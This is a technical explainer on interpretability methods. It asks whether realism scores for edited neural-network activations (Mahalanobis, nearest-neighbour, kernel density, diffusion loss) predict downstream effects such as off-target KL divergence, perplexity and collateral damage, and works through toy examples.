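# Do Realism Scores Predict What an Activation Edit Does Downstream?

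## Activation edits, realism scores and what it means to validate them

An activation edit is a change to a neural network's internal numbers while it runs. Researchers use these edits to correct a concept that an image classifier has predicted wrongly, steer a language model's behaviour, or test hypotheses about how a network arrives at its answers. A realism score measures how typical the edited numbers are of those the network produces on ordinary inputs. Several recent methods rely on the assumption that a poor score goes with a damaged output, which researchers can test empirically.

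### Hidden states and the path of an edit

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next layer. This list is called a hidden state, or activation. An image classifier may have one hidden state per image at a given layer, while a language model has one for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its text. Researchers call a hidden state natural if the network produced it from an ordinary input without edits.

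A list of d numbers is also a point in a space of d dimensions, so two hidden states have a distance between them and a large collection of states has a shape. The dimension is high, at 2,048 and 4,096 for the two Llama language models that Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*.

Most current language models are transformers, whose hidden states build up by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running total the residual stream. At each token position the model starts from a vector for the token itself, and every layer adds its result to that vector. A layer has two parts: attention heads, which bring in information from the current and earlier positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token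 Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in a form that translates directly into words:

state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model normalises the state and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives one number per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities for the next token.

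In a standard transformer the residual stream is the only channel between layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states formally, and an edit to it therefore has only one way to reach the output. Suppose a researcher adds a vector δ to the state at layer 10, at one token position, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. The additive structure then gives the difference that the edit makes to the final state at that position:

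change in final state = δ + the changes that δ causes in the outputs of layers 11 onwards

The first term passes through unchanged. Elhage and colleagues noted that information persists in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, and found hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. The second term depends on the weights of the later layers and can be larger or smaller than δ, or cancel part of it. Attention heads at later positions also take the edited state as input, so the edit spreads to tokens the researcher did not edit. A score computed at layer 10 reflects where δ puts the state, but not how layers 11 onwards respond.

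### Four kinds of edit

The simplest edit adds a steering vector v to the state h, giving h′ = h + αv, where v is a direction associated with some behaviour and α is the edit strength. Researchers most often obtain v by averaging the states for prompts that show the behaviour and subtracting the average state for prompts that do not (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025, *In-Distribution Steering*).

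Patching replaces all or part of a hidden state with what the network computed on another input. In an example from *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a researcher takes a state from the prompt "the capital of Italy is" and inserts it while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, this shows that the replaced state carries information about the country.

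A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network that learns to reconstruct each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers replace the original hidden state with the reconstruction to check how much information is missing. The gap can be considerable. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million entries, in which the replacement made the model predict text only as well as one trained with 10% of the compute.

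The last kind of edit uses a concept probe, a small classifier trained to predict a human concept from the hidden state. The researcher changes the state until the probe outputs the corrected value, then runs the rest of the network on it. Unlike steering with a fixed vector, this gives every input its own edit.

### The running example: correcting a concept in an X-ray classifier

A doctor might use a network to decide whether a chest radiograph shows any abnormality. If the doctor sees fluid in the lungs, a concept the network seems to have missed, they may want the prediction to take it into account. Concept bottleneck models make this easy because they compute their prediction from an explicit list of concepts, which a user can overwrite. An ordinary "black-box" classifier has no such list. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) introduces a procedure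 for these classifiers.

They first train a probe q on a small set of images with concept labels, so that q(z) predicts the concepts from the hidden state z at a chosen layer. Given the doctor's corrected concept values c′, they then search for an edited state z′ that minimises

λ · L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

Here L is the probe's prediction error against the corrected values, and d is a distance, Euclidean in the main experiments. The constant λ sets the balance between agreeing with the doctor and staying close to the original state. The remaining layers then compute a new prediction from z′.

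The distance in this formula is between the edited state z′ and its own starting point, so nothing in the formula keeps z′ near natural states in general. A short move can still end in a region that no ordinary input reaches. To check for this, Laguna and colleagues plotted a batch of original and edited states from synthetic data along the two directions in which the states varied most. With λ at 0.2, the edited states mostly stayed close to the originals, but at 0.4 many lay visibly outside the cluster of natural states.

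On the same synthetic data, they varied λ from 0.2 to 3.2 and found that higher values made the corrections more effective. The setting that pushed states away from the natural population therefore also helped produce the intended change in output. This is weak evidence about realism scores because it rests on a two-dimensional plot at two settings, and the comparison measured only how well the network predicted its target, not what else the edits disturbed.

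The X-ray experiments used two public datasets with 14 attributes taken from radiologists' reports. One attribute, whether there was any finding, was the target, and the others were the concepts. Correcting the concepts in an ordinary classifier did not improve its predictions. The team suggested that the classifier may not have relied strongly on those attributes. This fits a general warning from Sharkey and colleagues that probes detect correlations in hidden states, not necessarily the variables that drive the output.

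Laguna and colleagues then fine-tuned the layers after the edit, leaving the earlier layers and the probe fixed, and the same procedure became effective. For a given image and correction, the edited state was therefore the same before and after fine-tuning, and any realism score computed at that layer would have been the same too. The edit's effect changed because the later layers had changed.

### Why anyone wants a realism score

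Measuring what an edit does takes a lot of computation. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) records how steering towards one behaviour alters 66 others, such as refusal or thoroughness. This took about 128,000 generated texts per model, and a second language model rated each one on all 67 behaviours. According to the paper, practitioners usually check for side effects only after steering, and on a few metrics chosen by hand.

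A realism score requires much less: a reference sample of natural states and some arithmetic on the edited state. It needs no labeled answers or generated text, and it can be computed before the network produces any output. Vogels and colleagues use such a score to control steering. At each token, they compute the largest edit strength that keeps the steered state within a set distance of the reference states, and they apply that strength before the model picks its next token. They set the distance so that 95% of the reference states fall within it.

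These savings have limits. Vogels and colleagues draw their reference set from prompts on which the model shows the wanted behaviour, so someone has to sort the prompts first. A detailed description of the natural states can also take considerable computation. Luo and colleagues trained generative models on one billion hidden states, and their longest run took 5.6 days on a single graphics processor. However, this training does not have to be repeated for each new edit.

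Such scores might also be expected to work because training adjusted the later layers only on natural states, so it did not fix how they should behave on other states. Luo and colleagues argue that strong steering moves states off-manifold, outside the region that natural states occupy, and that this makes the text worse. In one of their examples, a Llama model steered towards scientific testing methods fell into repeating "the determination of the method for". But a stronger edit both moves the state further and has a stronger direct effect on the output, and we can't tell from a single degenerate text which of the two caused the problem.

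### The validation question

To validate a realism score, a researcher computes the score and measures the off-target effect for many edits, then checks whether edits with higher scores tend to have larger off-target effects. A higher score means that the edited activation is less typical. An off-target effect is any change in output that the edit was not meant to produce. Common measures of its size are the divergence between next-token probabilities with and without the edit, the rise in the model's perplexity on ordinary text, and the accuracy lost on unrelated tasks.

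Four statistics recur in the answers. Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely pairs of numbers follow a straight line. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it reaches 1 if edits with worse scores always have larger effects, even when the relationship isn't a straight line. R-squared is the share of the variation in the outcome that a fitted prediction accounts for. For a straight line with one predictor, it equals the square of the Pearson correlation. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits outcomes with two values. It is the probability that a randomly chosen damaging edit has a worse score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation.

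Other papers use the same statistics for different purposes. Laguna and colleagues report AUROC for how well their classifier separates its target classes, not for a realism score. Ong and colleagues use Spearman correlation to check whether their measurements are reproducible. They rebuilt their table of side effects from two separate halves of the prompts, and the two versions correlated at between 0.73 and 0.86 across three models. Noise at that level also matters for validation, because even a good realism score will correlate imperfectly with an outcome that varies between measurements.

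A realism score has predictive validity only if it forecasts outcomes on edits that played no part in choosing it, and a correlation on one collection of edits does not establish that. Ong and colleagues had this problem with a different predictor, the similarity between two steering directions. On held-out behaviours, the best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and the best measure differed between models. Choosing the right measure would therefore require already knowing the side effects it was supposed to predict. The same problem arises when someone tries several realism scores, layers and reference sets and reports the best-performing combination.

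The correlation also depends on which edits are included. If they include weak and strong versions of the same edit, strength alone can raise both numbers and produce a high correlation. Researchers can guard against this with matched controls, which are comparison edits that equal the tested edit in some respect, such as length.

### Unusual, changed and harmful

Discussions of off-manifold edits often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that the edited state is unusual, that the output changed, and that the change was harmful.

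*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random steering vector almost surely produces a state that no prompt could produce. Prompts are finite strings of tokens, so the states they lead to form a countable set in a continuous space, and a randomly shifted state has zero probability of landing on one of them. This is true for shifts of any size, so the result cannot distinguish small edits from large ones, and researchers need a graded score to do that.

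An edit can produce an unusual state without changing the output. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point to the simplest case in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. The next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v with Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so the layer's result is the same however large v is. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries v past that layer, so the output stays the same only if v has no effect in the later layers either.

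Whether a change is harmful depends on what the edit was for. The doctor who corrects a concept wants the prediction to change, and a large change may be right. A user who steers a model towards short answers may find that it also sounds less expert, a side effect that Ong and colleagues mention, and may or may not mind. A researcher who is testing a mechanism needs more than the right output. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which an edit produces the predicted answer by switching on a unit that stays inactive for every natural input of that class. The output looks right, but the experiment shows nothing about how the network normally reaches it.

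An edit can also do damage by inserting an ordinary state. When a researcher patches the whole state from the Italy prompt into the France prompt, the inserted vector is natural by definition, so a score that compares single states with a broad reference set is unlikely to flag it. The model may then answer "Rome", which is false for the France prompt. The inserted state doesn't fit the surrounding text, and a score computed from one hidden state at a time does not measure that fit.

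## How distance and density scores are computed

Realism scores differ mainly in what they compare an edited state with: the state before the edit, the average natural state, the nearest natural states, a surface through them, or a learned model of the distribution of natural states. In the formulas below, x₁ to xₙ are the natural states in the reference set, μ is their average, d is the number of dimensions, and h′ is the edited state. A higher score means a less typical state, with one exception noted below.

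### From test inputs to edited states

Researchers first used such scores to find unusual inputs. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) scored candidate test inputs for image classifiers and self-driving systems. They recorded the hidden states that the training data produced, then measured how much each new input's hidden state differed from those. They called this score surprise adequacy and defined two versions of it.

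The likelihood-based version estimates the probability density of the training states and takes the negative logarithm of that density at the new state. It extends earlier work on detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to fool the network. The distance-based version, for classifiers, is a ratio:

distance to the nearest training state of the same predicted class ÷ distance from that training state to the nearest one of another class

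The denominator gives the distance a scale, which is missing when there are no classes. Kim and colleagues warned that a state far from another training state may still lie in a crowded region. On adversarial images, classifiers that used these scores reached an AUROC of up to 1.00 for handwritten digits and 0.95 for small photographs.

These results don't transfer directly to edits, because an adversarial image still passes through the earlier layers, which limit the states it can produce, while an edit can put the state anywhere. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) found 15 papers that had used the method in experiments within about two years of its introduction, including one that replaced the original formulas with Mahalanobis distance.

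### Edit length and Mahalanobis distance

The simplest score is the L2 length of the edit, the ordinary straight-line distance between the state before and after:

length = ‖h′ − h‖

The length of an edit can be computed without a reference set, but it doesn't show whether the edited state is close to natural states. Adding αv to a state gives a length of α‖v‖ for every input, wherever the result lands. To compare lengths across models, researchers can divide by the average length of a hidden state. Luo and colleagues set their steering strengths this way and observed that the added vector often had to be at least about as long as the state itself. Because length takes almost no computation, a more elaborate score is worth computing only if it predicts something that length does not.

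Mahalanobis distance measures how far the edited state is from the average natural state, relative to how much natural states vary:

M(h′) = √((h′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h′ − μ))

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the natural states vary in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives a step more weight in directions where the states vary little. Starting from the average, a step of length 1 gives a distance of 10 in a direction with standard deviation 0.1, but only 0.2 in a direction with standard deviation 5. Vogels and colleagues preferred this distance to Euclidean distance because they expected natural states to vary little along the concept's direction.

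The squared distance of h + αv is a quadratic function of α, so Vogels and colleagues can solve directly for the strongest edit that stays within their limit. If no strength brings the state within the limit, they use the strength that brings it closest.

Mahalanobis distance ranks states by density only if all points at the same distance have the same density and density falls as distance grows. *Genesis Steering* (2026) assumes an elliptical distribution, which guarantees only the first condition. A Gaussian distribution meets both, and its log density is a constant minus half the squared distance. A ring of natural states fails the second condition because its empty center has the smallest distance.

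### A circle on which two scores disagree

Suppose the natural states are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin. Their average is the centre, (0, 0). Each coordinate has variance 1/2 and the two are uncorrelated, so a state's Mahalanobis distance is √2 times its ordinary distance from the centre. Now suppose one edited state is at the centre and another is at (1.5, 0), outside the circle.

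The centre has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the best possible value, and the outer point has a distance of √2 × 1.5 ≈ 2.12. Distance to the nearest natural state ranks the two points in the opposite order, because the centre is 1 away from every natural state while the outer point is only 0.5 away from (1, 0).

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, so anyone who calls an edit realistic has to say which score they mean. The case also matters in practice, because replacing a state with the average natural state puts it exactly at the centre.

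Every natural state on this circle has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.41. A one-sided limit, such as the one Vogels and colleagues use, would not flag the centre, but a researcher who also flagged distances far below 1.41 would catch it.

### Nearest neighbours and the realism score for images

The k-nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from the edited state to the k-th closest natural state, x₍ₖ₎:

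rₖ(h′) = ‖h′ − x₍ₖ₎‖

With k = 1, a single stray point in the reference set can make a strange state look ordinary. Weiss and colleagues raise this problem for surprise adequacy. A larger k reduces the risk. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) points out that the nearest-neighbor method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

That paper first rescales every vector to length 1. This removes information about length, so the score cannot detect an edit that only makes the state longer. On the circle, rescaling moves the outer point to (1, 0), where its distance to the nearest natural state is 0. The centre has no direction, so it has no score.

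Even without rescaling, the raw distance doesn't adjust for local density, so a distance of 0.5 is large where natural states are close together and small where they are sparse. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) addressed this for image generators in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*. They ran real and generated images through a classifier and compared the hidden states at a late layer. They drew a ball around each real state, reaching to its k-th nearest real neighbour. Most experiments used k = 3 and 50,000 images. A generated image counts as realistic if its state falls inside at least one ball.

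Their realism score turns this yes-or-no test into a number for one state. Mordido, Yang and Meinel (2021), in *Evaluating Post-Training Compression in GANs using Locality-Sensitive Hashing*, give a version of the formula. Applied to an edited state, it becomes:

R(h′) = the largest value, over all natural states xᵢ, of (radius of the ball around xᵢ) ÷ ‖h′ − xᵢ‖

A value of 1 or more means that the state is inside a ball. Unlike the other scores, this one is higher for more typical states.

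With 100 evenly spaced natural states on the circle and k = 3, each ball has a radius of 0.126. The centre scores 0.126 and the outer point 0.251, so both count as unrealistic. With only four natural states, a quarter-turn apart, the radius grows to 2, the scores rise to 2 and 4, and both points count as realistic.

Sparse reference sets and outliers therefore make the balls larger. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) demonstrates this with a fake generated set that contains only the two training points farthest apart. The balls around them cover all the training data, and the set gets perfect scores for both quality and variety.

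Mordido and colleagues report that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues limit this problem by discarding the half of the real states with the largest balls when they compute the score for a single image. This removes rare but natural states from the reference set, so an edited state that lands near one of them may look unrealistic. *Rarity Score* (2022) also notes that a state very close to a natural one gets a high score whether the ball there is large or small, so the score does not separate rare states from common ones.

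### Distance from a fitted surface

Natural states may lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space. Grant and colleagues define two scores that approximate such a surface with flat pieces.

The first, local PCA distance, uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Around each natural state xᵢ, they take its nearest neighbours and keep enough directions to cover 95% of the local variation. These directions define a flat patch through xᵢ, and the matrix Pᵢ projects onto it. The score is the part of the displacement that sticks out of the patch:

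local PCA distance = the smallest value, over all xᵢ, of ‖(I − Pᵢ)(h′ − xᵢ)‖

Moving any distance along a patch adds nothing to the score. This is reasonable close to xᵢ, but the patch extends infinitely, past the region where natural states occur.

The written description uses the distance to the patch at the nearest natural state, but the formula takes the minimum distance over all patches. On the circle, where the patches are tangent lines, the two give different scores. The tangent at (1, 0) is 0.5 away from the outer point, but the tangent about 48 degrees further round passes through that point, so the formula gives it a score of 0. Every point outside the circle lies on some tangent, so they all score 0 under the formula, while the centre scores 1. The effect should be weaker in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a thin patch rarely passes through a given point, but the formula's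 score can never exceed the distance to the patch at the nearest natural state.

The second score, local linear reconstruction error, measures how well a weighted sum of the k nearest natural states can reproduce the edited state:

reconstruction error = the smallest possible ‖h′ − (w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ)‖, with weights that sum to 1

Grant and colleagues call this sum a convex combination, but their formula allows negative weights. The sum can therefore lie far beyond the neighbours, whereas a convex combination has weights of zero or more and stays between them. For example, with neighbours at 0 and 1 on a line, the point 10 equals −9 × 0 + 10 × 1 and has no error. On the circle, any three neighbours can reproduce every point in the plane, so with k = 3 the error is close to 0 everywhere. Only the small penalty they add for numerical stability keeps it from being exactly 0.

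Grant and colleagues say they used ChatGPT to suggest and implement these additional measures. Anyone who reuses them should check whether the code follows the description or the formula.

### Kernel density

Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump on every natural state and adds the bumps up. With Gaussian bumps of width b, called the bandwidth, the density is, up to a constant factor:

p(h′) = (1 / (n·bᵈ)) × the sum over all xᵢ of exp(−‖h′ − xᵢ‖² / (2b²))

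The score is −log p(h′), as in the likelihood-based version of surprise adequacy.

The density ranking depends heavily on the bandwidth b. On the circle, the outer point has about 770 times the density of the centre when b = 0.2, but the centre has 1.9 times the density of the outer point when b = 1. The order switches at about b = 0.44. When b is small, only the closest natural states contribute, so the ranking follows nearest-neighbour distance. When b is large, all of them contribute almost equally, so the ranking follows distance from the average.

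Silverman's rule, one of the methods Grant and colleagues mention for choosing the bandwidth, uses the spread and number of the reference states. For this circle, it gives a bandwidth of 0.33 with 100 natural states and 0.48 with 10. Changing the number of states therefore reverses the ranking, even though the circle stays the same.

### Scores from a learned generative model

A generative model learns the distribution of natural states from examples, without a formula for its shape. Luo and colleagues trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. In training, they mix a natural state x with random noise ε:

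z = (1 − t)x + tε

Here t runs from 0, for no noise, to 1, for pure noise. The model receives z and t and predicts ε − x. To score an edited state, a researcher can put h′ in place of x and average the squared error over many random draws of noise:

denoising error = average of ‖prediction(z, t) − (ε − h′)‖²

Since ε − h′ equals (z − h′)/t, predicting it amounts to estimating the clean state h′ from its noisy version z. A well-trained model should do this better for states like those in its training data. For a strange state, its estimate tends to be something more natural, so the error is larger.

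The noise level matters in the same way as the kernel bandwidth. With very little noise, a perfect denoiser for the circle returns the nearest point on the circle, which is 1 away from the centre and 0.5 away from the outer point. With almost pure noise, it returns the average of the circle's points, which is 0 away from the centre and 1.5 away from the outer point. The ranking reverses again, so a denoising error should be reported with its noise level, or with the method used to average over several. At low noise, a real model also has to extrapolate when it scores an unusual state, because its training included few or no similar inputs.

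Luo and colleagues mention this use only as a future direction. Image researchers had already used diffusion loss to measure how typical an image is, and they suggest that high loss "might similarly flag unusual or out-of-distribution activations". In their experiments, Luo and colleagues used the model to modify steered states, not to score them. The model handles each token's state separately, so it is unlikely to flag the Italy state patched into the France prompt.

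A diffusion model of this type can also estimate the likelihood (probability density) of an edited state. A researcher traces the state back to noise and tracks how much the path stretches or compresses the space around it. In high dimensions, though, the densest point need not be typical.

### What high dimension does to the scores

Vogels and colleagues reduce the number of dimensions before they compute distances because distances become less informative in high dimension and density estimates need too many samples. As a simplified example of the distance problem, suppose hidden states have 4,096 independent, normally distributed coordinates, each with variance 1. Two random states are about 90.5 apart, with a standard deviation of about 1. An edit of length 10 to one of them in a random direction raises the expected distance to about 91.1, an increase of less than one standard deviation.

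Nearest-neighbour distance therefore barely changes under such an edit, unless the original state h is in the reference set. If it is, the nearest neighbour is usually h itself, and the score is the length of the edit. The k-NN realism score has a related problem, because the ball radii and the distances to the edited state are all similar, so their ratios are close to 1. The effect is milder in real hidden states because their coordinates are correlated, and its strength depends on how many directions the states vary substantially in.

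The problem with the circle's centre also affects Mahalanobis distance, in many more dimensions. The average squared distance over the reference set equals the number of dimensions, so natural states in the simplified case lie about √4,096 = 64 from the average state. The average state itself, at distance 0, is therefore unlike any of them. It also has the highest density, so a likelihood score would rank it as the most typical state.

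The covariance matrix Σ is also hard to invert. Grant and colleagues compared one type of edit with a sample of 2,000 natural states from a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions. They did not compute Mahalanobis distance, but a sample of that size would show no variation in at least 2,097 directions, so Σ would have no inverse. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ makes it invertible, but the constant alone then determines how much a step in those directions adds to the distance.

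Vogels and colleagues instead use PCA to keep only the directions with the most variation. They argue that this preserves the difference between states with and without the wanted behaviour, provided that this difference dominates the other variation. Changes in the discarded directions do not affect the score, so a steering vector that lies entirely in those directions gets the same score at every strength.

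Surprise adequacy has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues save computation by dropping neurons whose values vary little in the training data, so an edit that switches on a normally silent neuron could leave the score unchanged. A neuron of this kind produced the misleading answer in the small network that Grant and colleagues built.

More data helps kernel density estimation very little. In the simplified case, Silverman's rule gives a bandwidth of 0.996 with 2,000 natural states and 0.993 with a billion. At such widths, the closest natural state usually contributes almost all of the sum, so the density score ranks states in much the same order as nearest-neighbour distance. The factor bᵈ also makes raw values hard to compare, because doubling the bandwidth changes the log of this factor by 4,096 × log 2, or about 2,839.

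The surface-based scores have too few neighbours to capture the whole surface. Twenty neighbours span at most 19 directions, so the other 4,077 count as off the surface, and natural states outside the reference set will have large residuals too. For every score in this section, a raw value means little until the researcher compares it with the scores of held-out natural states, for example as a percentile.

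### Scores for a whole set of edits

Some measures compare two whole populations and give one number. Earth Mover's Distance is the main example. For two sets of equal size, it pairs each natural state with one edited state so that the total distance is as small as possible, then averages the distances within the pairs.

Two samples of natural states also differ by chance, so Grant and colleagues computed the distance between natural samples as a baseline. The distance from edited to natural states exceeded this baseline for all three methods they tested: adding a mean difference, replacing states with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions, and patching learned subspaces. They also noted that the measure did not always match how far the edited states appeared to diverge from natural ones in two-dimensional plots.

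Luo and colleagues used the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and covariances of two sets of states. With 50,000 states per set, the baseline distance between two samples of natural states was 0.22 for the smaller Llama model and 2.60 for the larger one. Sparse-autoencoder reconstructions scored 1.99 on the smaller model, about nine times its baseline, but the same score on the larger model would have been below the baseline.

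A good set score does not guarantee that each edit is suitable. If a researcher shuffles the hidden states among the prompts in a batch, the population stays the same, so the Earth Mover's Distance is 0, even though each prompt may now continue from the wrong state. Conversely, if every edit moves its state to the same natural point, each one passes a nearest-neighbour test, but the edited set has no variety.

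Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) therefore report both kinds of measure in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*. They removed a concept from an image's hidden state by subtracting its direction, and compared this with blurring or covering part of the image. In all six pretrained networks, subtraction had the lowest nearest-neighbour score and the lowest or joint-lowest Earth Mover's Distance. The two measures agreed here, but the nearest-neighbour figures are averages over many edits. Testing whether a score predicts the damage from individual edits requires a separate value for each edit, which Earth Mover's Distance does not provide.

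## How the downstream effect of an edit is measured

The output measures used to validate realism scores can rank the same two edits in opposite order, so a realism score that predicts one measure well may be useless for predicting another.

### Next-token KL divergence

Let p be a language model's next-token probabilities without the edit and p′ the probabilities with it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between them:

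KL(p ‖ p′) = the sum over all tokens y of p(y) × log(p(y) / p′(y))

It equals 0 when the edit changes no probability and is positive otherwise. All logarithms here are natural.

The divergence depends on which of the two distributions comes first. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) both put the original distribution first. In that order, the divergence grows without limit as an edit pushes a plausible token's probability towards zero. Suppose four tokens start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and an edit moves almost all of the fourth token's probability to the third, leaving the third at 0.1999 and the fourth at 0.0001. The divergence is 0.62 with the original distribution first and 0.14 with the edited one first.

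### Loss and perplexity

KL divergence shows that a prediction changed, but not whether it got worse. To find that out, researchers compare the prediction with the token that really comes next in a text. The loss is the negative logarithm of that token's probability, so an edit changes it by:

change in loss = log p(y) − log p′(y), where y is the token that comes next

An edit might change the four probabilities from (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.19, 0.01). The loss then falls by 0.64 if the third token comes next, rises by 2.30 if the fourth does, and stays the same for the other two. Weighting these changes by the original probabilities gives an average rise of 0.17, which is the KL divergence. KL divergence is therefore the expected rise in loss if the text follows the model's original predictions. Real text doesn't follow them exactly, so the two measures can differ, and an edit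 can even lower the loss.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A rise of 0.1 in the average loss multiplies perplexity by 1.105, whether perplexity started at 10 or at 40. The ratio of perplexities, or the change in loss, is therefore better than the raw increase in perplexity for comparing models with different starting points.

Researchers use the word perplexity for two different procedures. In one, they run a fixed text, usually written by people, through the edited model and record how well the model predicts each token. In the other, they have the edited model generate a text and use another, unedited model to measure how predictable that text is.

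Repetitive text can score very well on the generated-text version. Suppose steering makes a model repeat one short phrase twenty times, as in the loop that Luo and colleagues reported. The scoring model might have an average loss of 5 per token on the first copy, then 0.1 on the rest because it can predict the repetition. The average over all twenty copies is then 0.345, which gives a perplexity of 1.4. Lower perplexity counts as better, so the repeated phrase scores better than ordinary prose with an average loss of 3, which has a perplexity of 20.

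Perplexity on a fixed text is less prone to this error, because a model that predicts repetition gives low probability to a human author's varied words. But the model always receives the author's words as context, never its own mistakes, so perplexity may hardly rise if an edit causes a loop only when the model continues its own output.

### Separating the intended effect from the rest

Plain KL divergence counts every change in the output, including the one the researcher wanted. Suppose someone steers a model to predict "runs" instead of "run". The divergence grows as the model predicts "runs" more often, even if nothing else changes. If researchers validate a realism score against plain KL, part of the correlation may therefore come from edits working as intended rather than doing harm.

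Wang and colleagues address this with an off-target KL divergence. They define a concept by pairs of tokens that differ only in the target attribute, such as "run" and "runs", and set all of these concept tokens aside. They then rescale the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they sum to 1, and compare those:

p_off(y) = p(y) / (total probability of all tokens outside the concept)

off-target KL = KL(p_off ‖ p′_off)

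Another measure is the concept probability, the share of the concept tokens' total probability that goes to the wanted forms. In the table below, the first two tokens are "run" and "runs", and the other two are unrelated to the concept.

| | Probabilities | Concept probability | KL | Off-target KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.25 | – | – |
| Edit A | 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0 |
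| Edit B | 0.6, 0.2, 0.19, 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Edit C | 0.72, 0.24, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0 |

Edit A does exactly what the researcher wanted. Edit B leaves the concept unchanged and disturbs the other tokens. A is the larger change by plain KL, but B is more damaging by off-target KL.

The reversal occurs because plain KL weights the divergence within each group of tokens by that group's total probability. When an edit keeps the two groups' total probabilities the same, as A and B do, plain KL equals the divergence within the concept tokens times their total probability, plus the off-target KL times the total probability of the other tokens. In this example the other tokens hold only 0.2 of the probability, so B's off-target KL of 0.83 adds just 0.17 to plain KL.

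Edit C lowers the total probability of the unrelated tokens by 0.16 without making "runs" any more likely relative to "run". The off-target KL is still 0, because the probabilities of the two unrelated tokens fall by the same factor and the rescaling cancels that change. The measure also ignores changes among the concept tokens. If the concept tokens include "runs" and "walks", an edit that wrongly replaces one with the other can still score 0.

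Rescaling can also exaggerate damage. If the tokens outside the concept hold only 0.002 of the probability, a reshuffle like the one in edit B still gives an off-target KL of 0.83, though it adds less than 0.002 to plain KL. For these reasons, it makes sense to report both measures.

Weak steering can also produce a low off-target KL. Wang and colleagues therefore compare methods at the same intended effect, steering each text to concept probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and measuring the off-target KL at each. On GPT-2 Small, a small language model, five existing steering methods typically had off-target KLs 1.4 to 6.5 times that of the new method. Each ratio excludes cases where either method failed to reach the target, so the ratios cover different sets of between 198 and 337 cases.

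Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of verb ending, whose concept tokens are easy to list. No such list exists for a behaviour like politeness or refusal, which can take any wording. Measuring the off-target effects of editing such a behaviour requires testing other behaviours.

### Why logit distance and KL can disagree

Some methods measure an edit's effect by how far it moves the logits, the numbers that the softmax function turns into probabilities. Xu defines logit distance by subtracting the average change from each logit's change, then summing the squares. The subtraction is necessary because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

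Logit distance weights every pair of tokens equally, while KL divergence, for small changes, weights each pair by the product of their probabilities. In Xu's example, the model may be evenly split between "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". Raising one of these logits by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27, with a KL of 0.12. Making the same two changes to tokens that each have a probability of one in a million gives the same logit distance, 0.5, but a KL below one millionth.

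Xu edited the final hidden state of ten language models. The matrix that turns this state into logits amplifies some directions much more than others. Xu replaced the state's component along the 5% of directions amplified least with an average from other documents. For comparison, Xu also made changes of the same length along random directions.

Changes along the least amplified directions moved the logits less than random changes did in every model, but their average KL and average rise in loss were several times as large. This is probably because the top-ranked tokens differ along these directions, even though the vocabulary as a whole hardly varies there. The excess in KL disappeared when Xu raised the softmax temperature, which spreads probability over more tokens.

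The results varied a lot between documents, which the averages don't show. The KL was larger than for the random changes in only 47 to 68% of documents, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. A realism score that ranks edits correctly on most documents could therefore still miss most of the damage. Xu tested only the final hidden state, where no later layer can alter the effect, so the size of the disagreement at earlier layers is still unknown.

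### Collateral damage in classifiers

For a classifier, the simplest outcome is the change in accuracy. But this is a net figure, and an edit that breaks as many predictions as it repairs leaves accuracy unchanged. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore report two rates. Error correction is the share of originally wrong predictions that become right. Collateral damage is the share of originally right predictions that become wrong. Together they determine the new accuracy:

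accuracy after = accuracy before × (1 − collateral damage) + (1 − accuracy before) × error correction

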